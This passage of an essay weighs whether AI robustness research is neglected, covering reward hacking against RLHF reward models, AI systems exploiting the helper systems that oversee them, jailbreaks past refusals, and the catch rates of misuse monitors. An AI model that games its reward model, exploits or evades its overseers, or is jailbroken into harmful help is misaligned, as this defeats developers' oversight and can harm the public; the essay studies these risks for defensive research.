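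The argument also assumes that the required level of reliability stays fixed, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of Critch's post. Critch believed that technical research does most good by preparing for "governance demands", meaning social and political pressure on companies to make their technology safe or fair. Companies can call a demand impossible if the solution is ten years away, but much less easily if it already exists. By the same logic, progress on robustness could lead governments to insist on more of it, and companies would then release more reliable systems.

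Shah made the related point in the comments that many demands will be for AI systems to satisfy a vague property such as fairness. Developers would need a way to train for the property and then a way to ensure that it holds in every situation, and the second task is out-of-distribution robustness. Shah expected this combination to work within a decade for some purposes, such as ensuring that language systems almost never deceive people into thinking they are human. On this view, robustness deserved a much higher score by Critch's own standard.

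The evidence for a fixed threshold is even weaker for adversarial robustness. OpenAI released GPT-4 although people could jailbreak it by rewording their questions, so it didn't wait for a model that could resist attack. When a company doesn't require that resistance before release, better defenses can make the product safer without changing the release date. Critch's argument would apply if a company were holding a product back because people could jailbreak it, since a better defense would then let the company release it.

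Robust image classifiers were also unlikely to speed up products because robustness seldom came with broader improvements. According to Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, his co-author on the 2022 ratings, nearly all the methods for making vision models robust did nothing for their general abilities. Adversarial training made vision models much less accurate on ordinary pictures. Text was a partial exception, since adversarial examples written by people seemed to make language models more capable.

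### More capable systems might become robust anyway

If robustness comes with general progress in AI, specialists don't need to work on it. Writers who raised this argument in print mostly presented it as a possibility to consider or an objection to answer.

FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* suggests that an advanced AI system with the right goals might not be dangerous even if attackers could exploit it, especially if it could improve itself and repair the fault. For this to work, developers would have to align the system before it was robust, and the system would then have to find and fix its own weaknesses before anyone seriously exploited them. This would be difficult if the developers also needed robust AI systems to help align it.

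The same researchers considered the possibility that even superintelligent systems can never be fully robust. Such systems might often exploit one another and cause chaos. They might instead hold back for fear of retaliation, as nuclear powers do, or agree to modify themselves so that none would exploit the others.

Some people made a version of the argument about anomaly detection, which means getting a model to notice inputs unlike anything it has seen. They thought more intelligent models would do this easily. Hendrycks and Woodside, who reported this view, found it hard to believe that even a superintelligence would recognise every unprecedented event as soon as it started. They were more definite about adversarial robustness, which they said general capabilities "barely helped".

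### Small changes to pictures

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said that nobody is in danger from a cat labelled as guacamole. But Carlini also said that the example revealed a fundamental weakness in machine learning models, which is that someone can easily make them perform terribly in settings that do matter.

Hendrycks and Woodside listed several criticisms of academic robustness research without endorsing all of them. These included that it studied a narrow range of attacks, that little knowledge seemed to pass between research on images and research on text, and that it was unclear how much strong AI would depend on continuous inputs like images for anything other than perception.

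Hendrycks and Woodside still thought images were worth studying because they offered a preview of what defenders would eventually face. Attacks of every kind should get stronger as AI improves, and attacks on images were already stronger than attacks on text. An attacker can change a pixel's value by a tiny amount and calculate which direction will do the most damage, which is called a gradient attack, but words can't be changed by tiny amounts. Whether this justifies the work depends on how many of the lessons carry over to other systems, and they admitted that few had done so yet.

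Critch had a different complaint about relevance, which was that people who worked on out-of-distribution robustness rarely thought at length about the structure of society or about human values. In Critch's opinion, this left the field "collectively blind" to the consequences of the technologies it would help build. Critch considered a paper by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich the most valuable. It was about making both AI and human organisations robust, and had eight citations two years after publication.

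Some of the harshest criticism came from robustness researchers. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) blame a decade of poor progress partly on the field's own aims. Researchers focused on improving their scores and neglected rigorous, standardised testing, so they produced defenses that looked effective until later tests showed that most were flawed. Such bad measurement could waste just as much effort in a field with a realistic threat model.

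The complaint about pictures implies that the relevant work is less crowded than the number of papers suggests. It is therefore a poor reason to avoid robustness research, though it is a good reason not to write another paper about small perturbations.

### Where the researchers disagreed

Christiano and Shah both thought that Critch had undervalued research on out-of-distribution robustness. Christiano saw its basic goal as making sure that a system kept some desirable property even though developers could test for it only during training. Critch seemed to think this was the easy part of the problem, or to doubt that the field was making progress on it. Christiano answered that many people expected much of the harm from AI to come from behavior that developers would have recognised as bad if they had seen it in training.

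Critch did think the question was worth learning about. Suppose AI systems will make a million important decisions, any of which could cause a disaster. To be even 55% sure that all of them will be safe, people need to be about 99.99994% sure of each one on average. Critch wanted to know how anyone could be that confident after a thousand successful trials in a controlled setting, when the setting keeps changing. This was the main reason Critch gave the area 4/10 for educational value.

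Nanda, who had just started work on interpretability at the AI company Anthropic, included robustness in a short list of approaches that seemed useful across many possible futures. Many fears about AI concern accidents, in which a system does well in training and then behaves badly in the real world. Understanding such failures seemed valuable to Nanda even without a specific story about how a catastrophe would happen. But when a reader asked how to divide resources, Nanda was most excited about interpretability and about making sure that a system learns the goals it was trained for.

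Hendrycks and Woodside gave adversarial robustness their top rating for importance because they considered high reliability necessary for safe superintelligence. They gave it a middle rating for tractability because progress had been slow but projects were ready to start.

Critch rated a wider field, but that alone doesn't explain why the two sets of scores differ. Hendrycks and Woodside also rated anomaly detection (or out-of-distribution detection), giving it three dots for importance and two each for neglectedness and tractability. Anomaly detection clearly falls within Critch's category, and Critch's reading list for the area included a paper on it by Hendrycks. Yet Critch gave the whole category 1/10 for helpfulness.

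Hendrycks and Woodside agreed with Critch that plenty of people were working on robustness, but they disagreed with him about what was likely to cause a catastrophe. Hendrycks and Woodside worried that an AI system might find and exploit errors in another system's model of human values. Critch worried more about what would happen when many people, companies and AI systems interacted, even if each system did what its own user wanted. In the comments, Christiano suspected that Critch's unusual rankings came mostly from unusual estimates of the risks. Critch later wrote that an existential failure was most likely to come from problems other than individual systems having the wrong goals.

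Hendrycks and Woodside also made exceptions to their low neglectedness rating for robustness. Academics seldom studied the robustness of very large systems because they couldn't afford the computing power. Few people were preparing for attackers with large budgets and methods that nobody had specified in advance, although these attackers were the most relevant to Hendrycks and Woodside's own worries about advanced AI.

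## How robustness failures could contribute to a catastrophe

The attacker that most worried Hendrycks and Woodside could be the training process of another AI system. That process searches for whatever earns a high score, and it may find answers that a faulty judge model overrates. A more familiar worry is that someone will jailbreak a capable model and use it to hurt a great many people. In both cases, other researchers have replied that developers can manage the danger even if models stay easy to fool. If they are right, robustness research is much less important than its supporters thought, and the newcomer could decide against it without checking how many people already work on it.

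### Training against a flawed judge

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts human judgments by giving every answer a score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The standard formula for turning scores into predicted choices is:

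chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Equal scores give an even chance, and a one-point lead gives about 73%.

The reward model has learned from a limited set of answers. As training continues, the language model produces answers less and less like them, and the reward model may score some of these far too high. Training then reinforces those overrated answers, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Each one is in effect an adversarial example, although nobody intended to make it. As *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out, the "adversary" may be a fairly stupid optimization process, such as the routine procedure that adjusts a network during training.

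Hendrycks and Woodside applied the argument to more ambitious systems. Developers might one day train a model of human values and set another AI system to maximise its score. If the value model had exploitable errors, the second system could find them and do something terrible that scored well. If developers could make such errors hard enough to exploit, the best way to get a high score would be to do what they had intended. Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that a fully robust model of human values should be safe to optimise. This assumes that the model has learned the right values. A reward model that predicted people's judgments perfectly would still reward answers that fool people.

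They also listed, but did not endorse, the objection that two intelligent systems able to reason about each other would collude, so making one of them harder to fool would achieve nothing. They wanted the people and systems that watch AI for destructive behavior to be robust to adversaries.

FAR.AI's researchers put these worries into one framework, in which "helper" systems train or check a more powerful "main" system. The risk depends on what the main system would gain by exploiting the helper and how capable it is of doing so, given its computing power and knowledge of the helper. The researchers rated five kinds of plan and called the ratings subjective.

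| How developers align the main system | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a reward model, as in RLHF | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight: AI systems help people judge work that is hard to judge unaided | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning: the system copies human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative amplification: a system that copies people becomes stronger by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
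| Auditing tools that test or inspect the system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings depend more on a system's incentive to exploit the helper's errors than on its ability to do so. In RLHF and scalable oversight, training maximizes the helper's evaluation, so it favors any answer that the helper overrates. Imitation learning rewards only resemblance to the demonstrations, so the closest equivalent to reward hacking is overfitting, which is fairly harmless. A system that consults copies of itself is well placed to find their weaknesses, but it has an incentive to avoid questions that would make them fail.

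Developers can't simply choose the methods with the lowest ratings. Imitation learning produces systems that are about as capable as the people they copy, and auditing doesn't align a system that turns out to have the wrong goals. The methods that might align a system more capable than its teachers mostly have medium or high ratings.

The researchers mainly feared that a highly capable system would come out of training with the wrong goals. They also worried that an aligned system might be unable to keep malicious people or misaligned AI systems in check if others could exploit it. They didn't expect a catastrophe to follow directly from a helpful system getting confused, and many errors would be tolerable. In their example, a self-driving car gets 1 point for arriving, loses 10 for crashing, and mistakenly gets 3 for circling the block when it sees certain stickers on road signs. Someone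 could use the stickers to waste the passenger's time, but the car would still have a strong incentive not to crash.

Robustness here counts as "solved" once nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller failures remain. FAR.AI's researchers estimated a 20% chance that it would be solved before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society) arrives, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. They therefore thought it 80% likely that developers would have to rely on exploitable AI helpers to align the first transformative systems.

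### What happens when the judge stays fixed

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much damage results from optimizing language models against an imperfect judge. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of the human. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 90,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its picks. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and used the large one to measure the true quality of the results.

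The true score rose at first and then fell, while the small judge's score kept climbing. One way to optimize is to generate n answers and keep the one that the small judge scores highest. For this method the results fitted a simple formula:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the ones the language model originally gave. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly the judge's errors reduce them. The true score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the second d becomes log d, and by that formula the gains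 disappear at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

Larger judges and more training data gave higher true scores. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. More surprisingly, a language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the judge no more than one with 1.2 billion did. The gap between the judge's score and the true score was nearly the same for both. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who expects more capable systems to be better at exploiting their judges, but the result comes from only two model sizes.

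The fall in the true score must have come from errors in the judges that weren't simply random, such as wrong scores for answers unlike those in their training data. In Gao and colleagues' model of simple random error, some of the optimization selects for noise, so the true score rises more slowly than the judge's but never falls.

A low true score in this experiment meant a poor answer to an ordinary request, which put nobody in danger. The judge also never received corrections, whereas developers who use RLHF can ask their human raters for more feedback.

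### Whether fresh feedback is enough

In the comments under *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argued that this kind of RLHF doesn't need a robust reward model. In his view, if people keep rating answers during training, they will see the ones that exploit the reward model and rate them poorly. Developers will then update the reward model, and the exploit will stop earning a reward.

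The updated reward model will have other flaws, but Greenblatt thought it only had to be mostly right about the answers the language model was currently giving, until more feedback arrived. Each round of feedback makes it safe to optimize a little further. A less robust reward model needs more rounds, which lowers sample efficiency, the amount of improvement the developer gets from a given number of human judgments.

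Greenblatt thought developers could cope with this. As he understood it, sample efficiency improved as models grew, and RLHF was already popular with companies, which had commercial reasons to improve it further. If it did need improving, he thought robustness research was probably not the best way to do so. He also mentioned Direct Preference Optimization, then a new method that trains a language model on human choices without a separate reward model.

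The argument depends on two conditions that Greenblatt stated. People must be hard for the AI system to fool, since otherwise more feedback will only teach the reward model their mistakes. The stakes of each answer must also be low, so that people can correct an error before it does irreparable harm. Cases where one action could be disastrous are therefore an exception, and a large one in a discussion about catastrophe. For these cases, Greenblatt agreed that a reward model that never gave a very bad output a decent score would be extremely useful, because developers could use it to block such outputs, but he added that this might look quite different from current work on adversarial robustness.

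Adam Gleave, a co-author of the FAR.AI paper, replied that the number of human judgments needed might be enormous. Suppose a reward model has 20 quirks that can combine to produce overrated answers. Twenty corrections are enough if correcting one example of each quirk fixes every combination, but people need to make more than a million if they have to correct each combination separately. In that case, Gleave said, developers might as well drop the reward model and have people score the language model's answers directly.

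Gleave thought that experience with adversarial training supported the pessimistic case. Adversarial training with practical amounts of computing power had made models more robust but still left them vulnerable. RLHF with fresh feedback is in effect an incidental form of adversarial training, and Gleave saw no reason to expect it to work better.

Greenblatt pointed out that RLHF was working well in practice. Gleave agreed, but thought it might stop working well as models improved. In 2023, RLHF mostly brought out abilities that a language model had already picked up from human writing, which took little feedback. To make a model much better than any human at a task, developers might have to teach it something new, which would take far more training. Collecting enough fresh human judgments would be too expensive, so they would rely on the reward model for longer stretches, and the language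 model would exploit it before new judgments could correct it. One objection in the discussion was that a model may already have to be more capable than people to predict the writing of many of them well, in which case bringing out its existing abilities could be enough for superhuman performance.

Both of them expected that it would help to penalize the model for moving too far from the original language model. Developers commonly subtract such a penalty from the reward, basing it on the KL divergence between the two models. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping training early. It limited the damage by limiting the optimization, and did not let them get a higher true score from the same judge. They warned that this result might depend on the details of their set-up. If it holds generally, the penalty would protect a developer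 who was content with a modest improvement, but not one who needed the long training Gleave described.

### Where the dispute stopped

Greenblatt also questioned whether a hacked reward model would be dangerous. He expected it to produce a less useful AI system early on, because a language model doesn't need to be clever to exploit a reward model. He thought companies would notice the problem and have good commercial reasons to fix it.

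He tried to list everything Gleave might be worried about. Sample efficiency could get worse as models grew, or it could keep improving and still not be good enough. Or a hacked reward model could do harm unrelated to sample efficiency, for example by giving the language model practice at lying.

Gleave found all of these plausible but was most concerned about the last. If training rewards bad behavior, it may develop a part of the model that works against the developers. They can penalize the behavior once they discover it, but Gleave didn't know whether this would remove the harmful part or only make it better at fooling the training process. To avoid this, the reward model only has to be reliable on the kinds of answers the language model is likely to try next. Gleave thought existing reward models weren't even that reliable.

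Both sides accepted that reward models were easy to exploit under enough pressure. At the end of the discussion, they still disagreed about whether rewarding the wrong thing for a time causes lasting damage, and evidence about image classifiers would not settle that.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested part of the question in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* by training a small language model, with 410 million parameters, through four rounds of feedback. In each round, a larger reward model, again standing in for human judges, provided new judgments on answers to 1,000 instructions. They compared several ways of carrying the data, the reward model and the language model over from one round to the next.

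Fresh feedback helped. After one round, pushing the language model far from its starting point drove its true score below zero. By the fourth round, this no longer happened if the researchers restarted from the original language model each time. The best approach combined these restarts with training the reward model on all the feedback collected so far. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some exploitation of the reward model remained with every method the researchers tried.

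Results were much worse when Wolf and colleagues kept training the same language model from round to round instead of restarting. The model exploited the judge again in the second round and never recovered, even with new feedback. They attributed this to its answers becoming less varied. This supports Gleave's general point that early mistakes can be hard to undo, but it isn't evidence that training made the model hostile.

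In a discussion with Greenblatt, Gleave had suggested a similar remedy. Developers could train a language model against the current reward model and use human feedback on the result to correct the reward model. They would then return the language model to its last checkpoint and retrain it with the corrected reward model, so that it kept nothing it had learned from mistaken rewards. Gleave expected this to be slow and thought the slowdown would be a good measure of how much poor robustness hinders developers. Greenblatt couldn't see how the extra work would improve safety.

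The experiment supports Greenblatt's claim that people can repair a bad judge as they go, at least for a while. It can't show whether they could keep up with a system more capable than themselves, because the models were tiny and the simulated human applied one standard consistently and could never be wrong about it.

Gleave thought robustness was worth improving at the margin but largely intractable, and still preferred fault-tolerant methods. Greenblatt denied that RLHF needed robust reward models but said there were many other important reasons to improve robustness.

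### Catastrophic misuse

A commenter on FAR.AI's definition of "solved" noted that a system might go unexploited either because nobody is able to exploit it or because nobody gets the chance. The commenter suspected that, for some people, this distinction nearly determines how much robustness research matters. It is also the main issue in the debate about misuse.

In December 2023 Aidan O'Gara argued that robustness matters for preventing catastrophic misuse as well as for training. The chatbots of 2023 lacked key information about building biological weapons, but future models might help people make them, carry out cyberattacks or manipulate the public on a large scale. Jailbreaks get around models' refusals, and O'Gara didn't expect an easy fix after a decade of slow progress. O'Gara wanted more researchers to work on making models refuse reliably.

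O'Gara assumed that companies would keep the most dangerous models on their own servers, and that malicious people could send them requests. Anyone who can download a model can retrain it to cause harm, so its resistance to jailbreaks no longer matters much. O'Gara also saw value in imperfect defenses, because most would-be attackers don't know how to invent a new jailbreak and may give up if the known ones fail.

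Greenblatt replied that a company could prevent most catastrophic misuse with models no more robust than GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading systems of the time. He developed the reply into Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, with contributions from Buck Shlegeris.

To guard against biological weapons, the company would first leave the relevant biology out of its main model's training data. Scientists who need that knowledge could apply to use a separate model. They would have to prove their identity, for example with a passport, and pay perhaps five times the usual price. Several different AI monitors would check their requests and the model's answers, and human experts would review the most suspicious ones. If the experts caught someone seeking help with a weapon, the company would permanently revoke their access and report them to the FBI. It would also ban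 anyone caught attempting a jailbreak.

### How often a monitor has to succeed

Greenblatt had in mind a small group of people who aren't top experts and would get stuck without advice. He assumed they would need the equivalent of many hours of it. That means at least hundreds of requests, and possibly thousands, of which the company has to catch only one.

Suppose a company's experts can review the most suspicious 0.1% of all requests, and a skilled attacker's dangerous request has only a 5% chance of being among them. If the attacker needs 100 requests, the chance that all of them escape review is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the company has about a 99.4% chance of catching the attacker. In general, if each request has a chance p of getting caught and the attacker needs n requests, the company's chance of catching the attacker is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

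| Dangerous requests needed | If the company catches 1% of them | If it catches 5% | If it catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | over 99.99% |

The number of requests matters as much as the quality of the monitors. Greenblatt acknowledged that a model might occasionally give an answer so good that 1 to 30 requests would be dangerous. He doubted this but said that he wasn't an expert on biological weapons and that the point might be a crux. Monitors that catch 5% of requests would miss most attackers who make only ten.

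The calculation also assumes that the monitors catch or miss each request independently. Suppose instead that they catch 10% of the requests from half of all attackers and none from the other half. They still catch 5% on average, but after 100 requests from each attacker, the company will have caught almost everyone in the first half and nobody in the second, so its overall chance of catching an attacker is 50%, not 99.4%. Greenblatt proposed using several different monitors partly to make it hard for anyone to evade all of them consistently.

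The plan also depends on identity checks and permanent bans, because an attacker who could try again after each failure would eventually learn what works. The experts must also review flagged requests quickly enough to act before the attacker finishes. Greenblatt suggested suspending users with many flagged requests until those requests have been reviewed.

Finally, the plan works only if the attacker uses the model through the company's own service. Redwood Research's post says the plan does nothing about models that anyone can download. Letting customers retrain a model also complicates the plan, since they might teach it things that the monitors don't recognize.

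A 99.4% chance of catching each attacker may not be enough if many people try. With 200 independent attackers, the chance that at least one gets through is about 70%. Greenblatt's answer was that the company should shut down the service or make it much more reliable once more than three FBI investigations were open. If attackers came one at a time and the company closed the service after catching four, the chance that anyone had got through by then would be a little over 2%. The policy works less well if many attackers start at once.

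Cybercrime needs a different calculation because thousands of people already hack for a living, and AI would add to the harm mainly by making their work cheaper. Greenblatt thought that keeping damages below $100 million might require only that criminals make fewer than 100,000 successful requests, assuming each does about $1,000 of damage. The company can therefore miss many more requests. But it can't easily confine programming skills to a separate service, and checking every customer's identity may be impractical. Without identity checks, a banned user may be able to come back. Reading customers' requests on a general-purpose service also raises privacy concerns.

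### What robustness would still add

O'Gara liked the plan but pointed out that it still relies on AI monitors. If they are easy to fool, the company must pay people to read more requests or accept that it will miss more attackers. O'Gara estimated the cost of having people read every request instead. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and makes ten requests a day produces 300 requests a month. If a reviewer needs 15 seconds for each and earns $5 an hour, reading them costs $6.25. At $15 an hour it costs $18.75, nearly the whole subscription. A monitor that could reliably clear 99% of requests would cut these costs by 99%, but O'Gara doubted that existing monitors were robust enough.

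Greenblatt answered that monitors didn't have to be that reliable. His plan already limited human review to between 0.01% and 1% of requests, and catching 5% of the dangerous ones would be enough. O'Gara accepted that monitors of the time could probably meet this standard. But new kinds of attack might make this harder, especially against models that accept images, and nobody had publicly built or tested such a system. Greenblatt agreed that more robust models and monitors would help considerably, but denied that they were necessary.

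Suppose better robustness research doubles the share of dangerous requests that monitors catch, from 5% to 10%. By Greenblatt's formula, the chance of escaping detection falls from 0.6% to almost zero for an attacker who needs 100 requests, and from 60% to 35% for one who needs ten. The same improvement prevents about 40 times as many successful attacks in the second case. So the value of another robustness researcher depends heavily on how much advice a group of amateurs would need, which is a question about biology.

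They also disagreed less about priorities than it might seem. Greenblatt thought that for most people, research on preventing misuse through a company's service was less valuable than research on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, partly because the safeguards against misuse seemed relatively achievable. O'Gara didn't claim that robustness was the best choice for any particular person, and thought it should make up no more than 5 or 10% of the research by people focused on AI safety. These views are compatible, because a field can deserve that share of a growing community's effort without being the best choice for the next person who joins.

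### Google DeepMind's position

Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, like Greenblatt's, relies on several kinds of defense. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) start by testing whether a model can help someone cause such harm. If it can't, they see no need for special safeguards. If it can, the company trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors how people use it, restricts its most dangerous abilities to approved users and protects it from theft. The company also uses AI to strengthen society's defenses, for example by finding and repairing weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

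The team's lead author, Rohin Shah, had argued with Critch that robustness deserved a higher score. Shah and colleagues say that refusal training needs jailbreak resistance, but concede that developers may never be able to make a model totally robust. They cite the decade of research on image classifiers, and Carlini's observation that with text it isn't even clear how to check for success. They therefore want developers to combine jailbreak resistance with the other safeguards.

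Developers also use AI classifiers that check a model's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway through if it is harmful. In a paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, researchers write rules for which content is allowed and which is restricted, then use them to generate training examples for the classifiers. They can revise the rules when a new threat emerges. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms are a key focus of the work.

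Shah and colleagues propose that a developer write a safety case before releasing a dangerous model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a particular use. Testers would try to break the safeguards. Because real attackers may put in much more effort than the testers can, the testers would get advantages such as full knowledge of the defenses or a deliberately weakened version of them. These tests can measure how hard it is to get at a dangerous ability, but Shah and colleagues say that researchers don't yet know how to turn that measurement into an estimate of overall risk. Greenblatt's calculation has the same gap, because he chose the 5% catch rate as an illustration.

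One careful company can't prevent misuse alone. As Shah and colleagues note, if its competitors don't take similar precautions, an attacker can use one of their models instead. This limits what robustness research and Greenblatt's safeguards can achieve unless other developers adopt them.

To address misaligned AI, the DeepMind team proposes searching for situations in which a system or its reward model behaves badly, partly through automated adversarial training, and adding them to the training data. The team would also continue training after release. This plan combines the fresh feedback that Greenblatt relied on with deliberate work on robustness. But the team expects that AI systems may become too capable for people to judge unaided, so it plans to have AI help with the judging. FAR.AI's researchers had put this approach, called scalable oversight, in their highest risk category because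 it depends on helper systems that the main system might exploit.

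## How crowded the field was, by papers, people, money and subproblem

Hendrycks and Woodside gave adversarial robustness their lowest score for neglectedness because "numerous researchers" were working on it, but they didn't say how many. A newcomer's marginal value depends on how much work other people are doing and on which problems, yet people who call the field crowded usually cite the number of papers, which is the easiest thing to count.

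### Papers

The number of papers grew quickly. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first ten years, counted more than 150 posted in the previous two years on the preprint site arXiv. Carlini (2018) wrote a reading list for newcomers that, by its last update in November 2019, linked to an unfiltered list of more than 1,000 papers. The longer list had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group at Waseda now continues it, using a classifier trained on Carlini's entries to find new papers every week.

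*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) put the total number of papers in the field at about 6,000. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues ran a simple classifier over about 612,000 arXiv papers from the previous ten years and found just over 10,000 that seemed to concern adversarial examples.

| Date | Papers | Where the count comes from |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | over 150 in two years | *Wild Patterns* |
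| November 2019 | over 1,000 | Carlini's list |
| 2021 | over 3,000 | Croce and colleagues |
| 2023 | about 6,000 | *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* |
| 2024 | over 9,000 | Carlini's talk |
| March 2025 | just over 10,000 | *AutoAdvExBench* |
| September 2025 | 13,697 | Carlini's list |

The last two rows are six months apart and differ by more than 3,000 papers. Some of that is growth, but some probably comes from differences in which papers were counted as being about adversarial examples. Either way, these figures don't support the claim that the field as a whole was neglected.

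These figures are a much weaker guide to how much usable work the field had produced. Carlini and colleagues wanted defenses to test AI agents on, so they filtered their 10,000 papers. A language model picked out 1,652 that might be about defenses. The researchers dropped those without public code, then chose by hand 211 that definitely described a defense and differed enough from one another. There were dozens of versions of adversarial training, for example, and an attack that broke one would very likely break the others. The team managed to run 46 of the 211.

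Papers could miss the final 46 out of 10,000 for reasons other than quality. Most of the failures came from outdated software or missing instructions, the researchers gave up on each paper after a few hours, and papers about attacks had already been excluded, whatever their quality. But someone who wanted to build on earlier defenses still had far less to work with than one would expect from the total. Counting the fiftieth version of adversarial training the same as the first also overstates how much ground the field had covered.

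How crowded defense research looks relative to attack research depends on which venues are counted. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) covers more than 400 papers from six leading venues over three years. About 74% of those at machine learning venues dealt with defenses, compared with 40% at computer vision venues. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) counted 21 papers on attacks and four on defenses at two major security conferences in 2023, which puts the share on defenses at 16%.

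Counts also leave out work that reviewers rejected. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* argues that early failures made the field too suspicious of new defenses, and that reviewers have rejected some because an unspecified adaptive attack might exist. One reviewer called a proposed defense "merely a clever version of gradient masking", meaning it hid the model's weaknesses from the usual search methods without removing them. That suspicion was reasonable after so many published defenses had failed, but the rejections mean that people may have put more work into defenses than the published record shows. Attack work is easy to undercount too. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers don't usually consider breaking one defense worth a paper, so a typical attack paper breaks eight, ten or thirteen at once.

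AI tools have made paper counts an even weaker guide to effort. A researcher can now have a model draft the text, write the code and run many of the experiments, so the same number of people can produce more papers. Attacks on image defenses are especially suitable for automation because a computer can check the result by measuring the classifier's accuracy on the altered images. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether an AI agent, given a paper and its code, can produce images that defeat the paper's defense. In early 2025 the best agent defeated 21% of the real defenses, and another agent defeated 75% of a set of simplified defenses written for teaching. Models have improved greatly since then. *AutoAdvExBench* points out that an agent that solved the whole benchmark would be producing research-quality results. A rise in the number of papers after 2025 needn't mean that more people have joined the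 field.

### People and money

The number of researchers is hard to estimate from the number of papers. Carlini's list grew by roughly 2,000 papers a year between late 2019 and September 2025. That output would require about 2,000 full-time researchers if each paper took one person a full year, but only about 500 if each took three months. In either case, more people would be listed as authors, because papers usually have several authors and many of them work mainly on something else.

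Using 500 instead of 2,000 in the formula makes a newcomer's estimated marginal value four times as high. That is a large error when comparing robustness with another big field, but it matters less when comparing it with a field of 20 people, because robustness is far more crowded on either figure.

Hendrycks and Woodside used citations as a rough substitute for counting researchers. They gave anomaly detection a middle score for neglectedness and noted that its most cited paper had somewhat more than 1,000 citations, while one adversarial robustness paper had more than 10,000. But citations reflect a paper's fame as well as the effort going into its field, because many people cite a well-known paper only in passing, in work on another subject.

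Spending is harder still to estimate. Most robustness researchers worked at universities and companies, which paid for the research through salaries, general grants and computing budgets. Funders who worry about catastrophe often announce one sum for a long list of topics. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which asked for proposals in 21 areas of AI safety research in 2025 and wanted to spend $40 million across them. That averages $1.9 million per area, but a funder has no reason to divide money evenly, so the average is a poor guide to what robustness received.

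For a newcomer worried about catastrophe, these funders' spending may matter more than the field's total budget, because these funders are more likely to pay for work on catastrophic failures. A field could have thousands of researchers and still receive very little of this money.

### The parts with few people

Several writers who called the field crowded also named parts of it that weren't. The table lists the gaps Hendrycks and Woodside identified in 2022 and weaknesses that *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* described in 2023.

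| Part of the field | The situation in 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|
| Very large systems | Academics rarely studied them because they lacked the computing power |
| Attacks not known in advance | Most research used particular, familiar kinds of image changes |
| Attackers with large budgets | Most research ignored large distortions |
| Unrestricted changes to inputs | No defense was effective outside toy problems |
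| Game-playing agents | Researchers had recently found ways to beat superhuman Go programs |
| Language models | Few lessons from images seemed to carry over to text |
| Spotting unusual inputs when an adversary is trying to disguise them | Researchers on anomaly detection paid this only slight attention |

Another gap was research on realistic attackers. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) analysed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning published at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks, 63% focused on computer vision and 80% ran experiments on standard benchmarks.

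Apruzzese and colleagues also compared the research with Facebook's defenses against spam. Most papers on evading a spam detector assume that a single classifier checks the content and blocks or allows it, and that the author sees the result at once. In a real company, the classifier is one part of a larger system, and users may not learn what the decision was, why it was made, or even that there was one. An attacker therefore can't easily use the trial-and-error methods that work in a laboratory.

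*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* repeats an estimate that only about 60 of the 6,000 papers used realistic settings. If the number of researchers is proportional to the number of papers, about 1% of the field's researchers work on realistic settings. If the broad and realistic problems are otherwise equal, that gap is large enough to rank them fairly confidently under 80,000 Hours' scoring system. The same person could therefore correctly score adversarial robustness as crowded and realistic adversarial robustness as neglected.

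Realistic attacks aren't necessarily the ones that could contribute to a catastrophe, though. The attackers that Apruzzese and colleagues describe are mostly spammers and phishers, for whom simple tricks are enough. The head of AI at the security company Sophos asked why anyone should prioritise adversarial examples when so many other, more common attacks already got past detection. For such companies, the area may be small because it isn't yet important. That reasoning doesn't apply to a training process that exploits a reward model, because training itself searches for errors, with no extra effort from anyone.

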